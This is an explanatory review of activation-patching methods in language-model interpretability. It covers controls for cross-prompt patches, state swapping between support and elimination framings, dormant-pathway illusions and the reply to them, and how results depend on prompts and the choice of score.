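The comparison prompts resemble the "larger" and "first" example. For instance, the source prompt might be a request for the largest of four numbers, and the target prompt a request for the smallest of the same four. In Llama, neither of the two heads changed the top answer on any prompt. A change to the largest number would have been ambiguous, because that number is both the source's finished answer and the result of applying the source's operation to the target. Using different numbers in the two prompts would remove this ambiguity.

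### What each control rules out

Each of Quirke's controls repeats the patch with one thing changed. If a control has about as large an effect as the main patch, the main patch isn't evidence that the operation transferred.

| Control | What the target receives | What a similar effect would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation | A state from a prompt that asks for the same operation in a different context | The patch moves general information about the source |
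| Same answer | A state from a prompt with a different operation but the same answer | The effect comes from the answer or from general disturbance |
| Same prompt | Its own saved state | The patching procedure itself disturbs the model |
| Matched random | A random change of the same size | Any change that large would do the same |

For comparisons in Mistral, moving the outputs of five heads changed the top answer on 9.9 percent of prompts, and the share of correct top answers fell from 73.0 to 64.5 percent. In the same-answer control, where source and target had the same answer, the share fell from 72.5 to 60.0 percent. A patch that conveyed only the answer should not have lowered that share, so the patch disturbed the model in some more general way.

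*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) has two further controls. One patches the same number of random heads from outside the circuit. The other patches in states from a source prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens. This should fail if a head conveys a particular token, but work as well as the original source if the head conveys an abstract rule. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) runs a similar test. It patches states from the written reasoning for one question into a different question, and treats any improvement as evidence that the states contain something reusable.

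### How much Quirke's failures show

Quirke ran the full set of controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and main task. Each task had 25 prompts, and the results for individual heads have no confidence intervals. The main tests covered only attention heads, but an operation could be in the MLPs, in the residual stream or spread over many heads. Even if a head did convey "largest", every other head could still read "smallest" in the target prompt.

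A failed transfer is more informative if the same method succeeds with a state already known to transfer. Quirke tried this in two settings. In Qwen, adding a function vector for comparison to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite operation, adding the same vector never succeeded.

The second setting was a two-layer transformer that Quirke trained to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit. One of three training runs produced a model with a compact state that specified the operation. In that model, the intervention switched the operation 94 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the strongest random control. Quirke treats the other two models as inconclusive.

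Neither setting shows that a head's output could override an explicit instruction in a full-sized model, as the main tests required. Quirke therefore concludes that some of the four kinds of evidence can be present without the others, but does not conclude that these models lack a portable representation of the operation.

Another test used compound arithmetic problems in Qwen, such as (a + b) × c and (a − b) × c. A direction in the residual stream clearly separated addition from subtraction, but adding it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. With 32 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 11 percent. The intervention also barely affected the output when switching one of the two ways, so that half of the result is weak.

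### Swapping states between support and elimination prompts

In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) exchanged internal states between two framings of the same multiple-choice question. In the support framing, the model has to reason step by step and pick the correct options, while in the elimination framing it has to pick the wrong ones. Both should lead to the same answer, but models are often right in one framing and wrong in the other.

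Gao and colleagues ended every prompt with a new token, unseen in training. They padded the instructions so that this token was always at the same position, then saved its hidden states in both framings. The states differed most in the middle layers. They swapped the states between framings in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B and layers 21 to 40 of GLM-4-9B, then let the models write their answers. They used 4,607 questions from the general benchmark MMLU and 1,015 Chinese medical questions from MedQA.

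Their agreement score is the number of questions the model gets right in both framings, divided by the number it gets right in at least one. Each cell shows this score as a percentage, before and after the swap.

| Model and questions | Support accuracy | Elimination accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.5 → 66.5 | 65.4 → 66.3 | 75.5 → 76.6 |
| Qwen, MedQA | 77.1 → 80.3 | 74.4 → 77.5 | 78.1 → 81.6 |
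| GLM, MMLU | 66.5 → 69.2 | 68.7 → 72.4 | 73.0 → 78.2 |
| GLM, MedQA | 75.9 → 76.8 | 73.5 → 77.9 | 78.7 → 82.5 |

Agreement rose by 1.2 to 5.3 points. Higher accuracy could explain part of this rise, because the score ignores questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer under both framings. But the figures also imply that the model answered fewer questions correctly under only one framing. For GLM on MMLU, this share fell from about 21 to 17 percent.

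Swapping the states raised accuracy under both framings. If the swapped states determined the answer, each framing would have produced the other's answers, so the two accuracies would have traded places and agreement would have stayed the same. On MedQA, Qwen reached 80.3 percent accuracy on support prompts with swapped states, about the same as a vote across both framings without a swap (80.2 percent). This may be because each swapped run combines information from both framings, much as a vote does.

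The controls don't test this explanation. Replacing the states with zeros or random values changed the responses much more than the swap did, but Gao and colleagues report only how much the text changed, not the effect on accuracy or agreement. A better control would swap states between two wordings of the support instruction, which the study already has. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would not come from elimination.

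StateSwap is good evidence that these states affect the answer, but not that the model computes the answer differently under the two framings. The instructions contain different words, so some difference between the states is unsurprising, and the model could apply the same method to both and only report the result differently. The paper concludes only that the states are "behaviorally relevant" in the tested models and question format.

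### Patches that open a dormant pathway

A patch can give the expected answer by a route that the model never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for patches that change a state along a single direction. Researchers use such patches to move one property, such as the position of the answer, and leave the rest of the state alone. For a direction $v$ of length 1,

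$$h_{\text{patched}}=h_{\text{target}}+\big(v\cdot h_{\text{source}}-v\cdot h_{\text{target}}\big)\,v$$

Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\,h_1+2\,h_2+h_3$$

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but can't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning that it is 0 for every real input. Patching from an input of 7 into an input of 3 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ changes the state from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3). The output is then 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, the same as for an input of 7. But the patch produced this output by activating the dormant second unit, and left the third unchanged.

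Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small with sentences about two people. One example has Mary and John go to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary". An earlier study had found that the model uses a signal for which name comes first. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction to move this signal in the MLP of layer 8 and another to move it in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Values above 100 percent mean that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

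| Where the patch was | Trained direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself. Patching the MLP's whole state didn't help at all. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. Makelov and colleagues argue that this site is less prone to the problem because everything earlier layers write at a position passes through it, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP.

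Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that such effects are ordinary in distributed representations. They argue that the test of removing the disconnected part would also reject the third unit in the small network, which does convey the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching the whole direction from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 5, but patching only the remainder gives 1.8.

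The remainder from this calculation is shorter than length 1, so it must be rescaled to length 1 for the patching formula. Patching along the rescaled remainder also gives 5. But the rescaled remainder of the misleading direction gives 5 too, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the hidden axes would swap the two directions' roles. Settling the dispute therefore requires evidence from real models.

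Wu and colleagues' objection is stronger for the MLP patch, which changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that halves the model's preference is still important. Both points are compatible with the most useful lesson, which is that a researcher who looked only at the 46.7 percent figure could wrongly conclude that the MLP conveys the order of the names. Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and such a direction may learn only to return the source's answer. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply by Wu and colleagues, later became a co-author of the version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) at the machine-learning conference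 ICLR.

### States the model would not normally produce

Patches can create states that no real prompt produces, and dormant pathways are one example of this wider problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate it with states that fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They found that three common intervention methods also produce states outside the normal range in real models.

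Such a departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. It is a problem if it activates a normally inactive pathway and the goal is to explain how the model normally finds the answer. Someone who only wants to control the answer may not care which pathway produces it.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily researchers could detect the problem. In four models with up to 7 billion parameters, they planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every test prompt, so that they knew which patches succeeded through them. When the task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", distance from the model's normal states identified these patches worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 for two common measures. Patches that succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer to normal states than patches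 that succeeded genuinely.

Trained directions were particularly vulnerable to the planted pathways. When the pathways drove individual units outside their normal range, 81 to 100 percent of these directions' successes on the pronoun task came mainly from the pathways. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence about the normal mechanism if the researchers trained the direction to succeed.

The results for whole-state patches in unmodified models are more reassuring. Liu and Chen repeated successful patches while holding later MLP units within their normal ranges, and never found a whole-state patch that depended on units outside those ranges. This check detected 80 to 94 percent of the planted cases in which individual units behaved abnormally, but at most 2.6 percent of those in which every unit stayed within its range but their combination was abnormal. The check covered only MLP units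 at the last position.

Even a whole-state patch can create an unusual combination of states, because it puts a state from one prompt alongside the other prompt's states at all the remaining positions. This is less likely when the prompts are closely matched.

### Dependence on the prompts and the score

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, found that patching results can depend on the order of the symbols in a prompt. They gave Pythia-410M long sequences of the letters B and C and measured how changing the number of each letter affected the model's preference between two answer words. Removing one attention head eliminated 91 percent of the effect when all the Bs came first, but removing 12 heads eliminated only 66 percent when all the Cs came first.

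They also took heads chosen for one ordering and patched them on prompts with a different ordering. Their score is 1 if the patch reproduces the effect of changing the counts, 0 if it does no better than no patch, and negative if it does worse. With eight heads, the scores ranged from −0.84 to +0.89. Someone who tested only one ordering could therefore have concluded that the heads transfer almost perfectly or not at all.

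Li and colleagues also tested whether the same heads matter for ordinary language. They removed eight heads chosen on symbol prompts and had the model decide which of two claims had more supporting reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they removed random heads from the same layers. The related patching experiments took their states from language prompts, not symbol prompts, so the study shows that the same heads can matter for both kinds of prompt, but not that their states are interchangeable.

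The choice of score can also change the conclusion. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns the right answer a probability of 0.505. A patch that lowers this to 0.5025 halves the logit difference, but the model still gives the same answer. A large relative change means little when the original difference was tiny, so studies should also report how many answers changed.

### Interpreting success and failure

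A successful transfer between two prompts, with good controls, shows that the later layers on the target prompt can use a quantity from the source at that site. This is direct evidence that the model responds alike on both prompts when the quantity changes, which is one part of shared computation. It doesn't show that the model derived the quantity in the same way. In the numbers example, suppose the patch conveys "second", and the "first of" targets return 9 and 2. Both kinds of prompt would then share the step that copies a number from a given position. But the model found that position by comparing the numbers on one prompt, and from the word "first" on the other.

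To test whether "larger" and "bigger" prompts also share the comparison, a researcher would have to patch the comparison's inputs. For example, moving the model's internal representation of one number from a "larger" prompt into a "bigger" prompt should change which number the model picks. The researcher would also have to check that the same components make the comparison in both prompts.

A failed transfer shows only that this patch at this site didn't move the quantity. The model might store the quantity elsewhere or spread it over several components, or other components might compensate for the change. The model might also store the quantity in different forms for the two prompts.

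Patching between prompts of the same kind can narrow down these explanations. Suppose a state from one "bigger" prompt reliably changes the answer to another "bigger" prompt, but a state from a "larger" prompt at the same site does not. Then the site affects the answer and patching works there, so the model most likely uses different states for the two wordings at that site. If patching between "bigger" prompts also fails, the failed transfer from the "larger" prompt is not evidence that the states differ.
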